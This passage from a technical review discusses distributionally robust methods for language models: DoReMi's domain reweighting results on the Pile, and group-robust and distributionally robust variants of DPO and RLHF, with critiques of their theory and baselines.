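However, excess loss can make a domain look as though it can't be improved when the reference model is bad at it only because it saw little of it. The proxy's excess loss on that domain is then small. Xie and colleagues partly address this by running the method again with a reference model trained on the new weights. On a second dataset, GLaM, the first round only did as well as equal weights, while the second did as well as weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

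### What the weights did for larger models

The main experiment used the Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains. The reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters each, the final model had 8 billion, and finding the weights took 8% as much computation as the final training run. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, and that of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose from 20.0% to 26.6%, and the model reached the baseline's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Perplexity fell on all 22 domains, including those whose share of the data shrank.

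Other proxy sizes gave much smaller gains for the same 8-billion-parameter model:

| Proxy size | Average accuracy | Log-perplexity on worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| None (default mixture) | 20.0% | 1.71 |
| 70 million | 21.1% | 1.63 |
| 150 million | 22.5% | 1.56 |
| 280 million | 26.6% | 1.46 |
| 1 billion | 22.4% | 1.58 |

A gain of 1 to 2.5 points is more typical than the headline gain of 6.5 points. When the proxy and final models were the same size, the average gain was about 2 points.

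Every domain has plenty of data. Each training run reads about 100 billion tokens, and even the smallest of the 22 domains, philosophy papers at 0.27% of the default mixture, supplies about 270 million. With this much data in each, having 22 domains adds almost no statistical error.

Optimisation is a bigger problem. The reference model has an excess loss of zero on every domain, so the worst-case excess of the minimax solution can't be positive. Yet the proxy models with 510 million parameters or more had higher perplexity than the ordinary model of the same size on all 22 domains. Group DRO thus failed to minimise the worst-case excess loss, even though the weights it produced were useful. Xie and colleagues suspect that the cause is scaling the loss by the weights instead of sampling in proportion to them.

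Theory doesn't fully justify step 3 either. Słowik and Bottou's result that DRO amounts to ordinary training on the right mixture requires convexity. The right mixture also depends on the class of predictors, which differs between 280 million and 8 billion parameters. The weights do change with proxy size. The 1-billion-parameter proxy put only 12% on general web pages and 33% on OpenWebText2, another web collection.

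### Later tests of DoReMi

DoReMi is still a common baseline in 2026, for example in *CausalMix* (2026) and *GEM* (2026). Its results against newer methods are respectable but not the best. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) reports these perplexities on SlimPajama, another large text collection:

| Mixing method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.13 |
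| RegMix | 4.51 |
| DoGE | 3.31 |
| DoReMi | 3.30 |
| Dynamic weights based on loss | 3.10 |
| DoGraph (the paper's own method) | 3.09 |

So DoReMi clearly beat equal shares, but a dynamic rule based on loss beat DoReMi and practically tied with the paper's own method.

RegMix's poor result is weak evidence about its value elsewhere. RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures, uses regression to predict the scores of untried mixtures, and picks the best. It needs a target score, whereas DoReMi is designed to do well on every domain. *RegMix-D* (2026), which extends RegMix, uses the loss on general web text alone as its target, which gives a method that optimizes for that target an advantage over one that doesn't. The paper also warns that fair comparisons are difficult because researchers use different collections, domain boundaries, model sizes and test tasks.

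### Preferences from several populations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses. It then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, its loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), with the margin

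m = β [ln(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))].

This is again the logistic loss, where π is the probability under the new model, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant.

Suppose 90% of annotators prefer response A to a prompt and 10%, all from one group, prefer B. Ordinary DPO gives a margin of ln 9 in favour of A, with a loss of 0.11 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. Minimising the larger of the two losses gives a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69 for both. This is fair, but a model that ranks neither response above the other is not much use to either group.

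Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this stalemate by adding the group to the prompt, so that the model can answer each group differently. They then minimise

the maximum over groups g of { average DPO loss on g },

using the group DRO update. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for an unrelated reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimisation.) Someone must then tell the model at deployment which group a user belongs to, which group DRO for image classifiers doesn't require.

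Their guarantee covers only optimisation and does not bound the loss on new data. It has the same 1/√T rate that Sagawa and colleagues proved for convex losses, and it applies when training changes only the last layer of the language model.

Such a bound would matter because the groups are small. The main experiment tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on survey questions from five countries, with 309 (China) to 712 (Japan) questions per country. For 309 examples, five groups and only 1,000 candidate models, the earlier finite-family bound allows a gap of 29 percentage points in accuracy at 95% confidence. Averaged over five runs, the robust method still improved the worst group's test loss and accuracy over the same training without group weights. Both versions used a squared loss instead of the logistic loss.

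Groups 2 and 5 were the two countries that started out worst. These are Egypt and Japan if the groups are numbered in the order Ramesh and colleagues list the countries. Japan has the most data, so a lack of data wouldn't explain its difficulty, and sampling the groups equally often wouldn't fix it.

Unlike topic CVaR and DoReMi, this objective subtracts no baseline. If 70% of a group's annotators agree on each pair, no model can have an average DPO loss below 0.61 for that group, while at 95% agreement the minimum is 0.20. The adversary would therefore put more weight on groups whose members disagree. The survey experiment does not show this effect because it always treats a country's most popular answer as the preferred one, which also removes the minority views within each country. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) proposes judging each group by its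 members' welfare relative to the group's own benchmark, instead of bounding the largest training loss.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and similarly difficult.

### A ball around the preference data

Other methods need no groups. The adversary can change the weight of every single comparison, within a limit. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, limit the total variation distance from the training data to ρ. For the reward model r, the objective is to minimise

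the maximum over distributions within ρ of { average of ln(1 + exp(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺))) }.

They make the later policy training robust in the same way, and apply the idea to DPO too.

Within a batch, the adversary moves a share ρ of the probability from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of 50 with ρ = 0.2, the weight of the hardest pair rises from 2% to 22%. At ρ = 1, the model trains only on the hardest pair in each batch, which is often mislabelled or a near tie.

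Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, where random guessing scores 50%. Average accuracy was 72.3% without robustness, 72.9% at ρ = 0.2, 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1. The gain at ρ = 0.2 is within the noise; accuracy rose 4.6 points on reasoning but fell 2.5 points on difficult chat questions.

Robust DPO did better. Its accuracy on MT Bench, a test of chat responses, rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4. But accuracy on held-out data from the training source also rose, from 60.9% to 64.5% at ρ = 1. The method may therefore be acting partly as a regulariser, as in Duchi and Namkoong's test with dog breeds.

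For reward models that are linear in fixed features, they state that 1/ε² steps with about 1/ε² comparisons each are enough for a worst-case loss within order ε of the best. The total number of comparisons grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. But the proof assumes that a batch of n pairs estimates the worst-case loss to within order √(ln n/n), which can't hold in general. The worst-case loss includes ρ times the largest loss in the whole dataset, and a batch of 1,000 pairs from a dataset of 400,000 has only a 0.25% chance of containing any particular pair.

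*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) trains DPO against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein or KL ball around the training distribution. The KL version uses the usual exponential weights, and the Wasserstein version adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input. This penalty approximates the true objective when the ball's radius shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so it corrects for sampling error more than it protects against a fixed shift.

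For models that are log-linear in fixed features, the parameters learned by robust DPO provably approach the robust optimum at the rate n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for plain DPO. The constants are so large that the bound is uninformative at realistic sizes. With β = 0.1, parameter vectors of length at most 10, 100 features and a million comparisons, the Wasserstein bound on the distance between the learned and optimal parameters is at least 55, although two such vectors can't be more than 20 apart.

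The argument for the Wasserstein theorem also has a gap. Its constant is exactly what Hoeffding's inequality gives for a model fixed in advance, but the model was chosen on the same data. The rate probably still holds. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, prove a rate of n^(−1/4) for a related method, where n is the size of the smallest group, and their bound includes the missing term for choosing the model, which is of order √(d/n) for d features. The bound depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one and matches the rate of non-robust training in favourable cases.

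### Robust preference methods compared

Jian and Yang also tested the methods side by side on text labelled by emotion, with six groups that they found by clustering. Their own method, TPO, combines group weights with small changes to the prompts and protection against flipped labels. With group weights alone, it reduces to the method of Ramesh and colleagues. These are worst-group accuracies, in per cent, for two small language models:

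| Method | Qwen, new group proportions | Qwen, all shifts combined | Llama, new group proportions | Llama, all shifts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| Group weights only | 76.8 | 76.1 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 78.9 | 78.8 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Group weights made almost no difference, even when the shift was a change in group proportions. On Qwen, the full TPO method reached 81.7% under that shift, but changing the prompts alone gave 80.4%. Wasserstein DPO beat plain DPO on nine of ten measures with Qwen and lost on nine of ten with Llama. A reward model supplied the preferences, and the clusters aren't populations of people, so the test provides little evidence about groups that actually disagree.

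The strength of the baseline matters here, as it did for image classifiers. Xu and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and report that KL-robust DPO raised its instruction-following score from 62% to as much as 75% and its mathematics score from 3% to as much as 24%. Its multistep reasoning score fell from 44% to 36% or lower. Jian and Yang tuned the same model with plain DPO on different data, and it scored 75% on instruction following and 20% on mathematics. Most of the reported gain may therefore reflect a poorly trained baseline.
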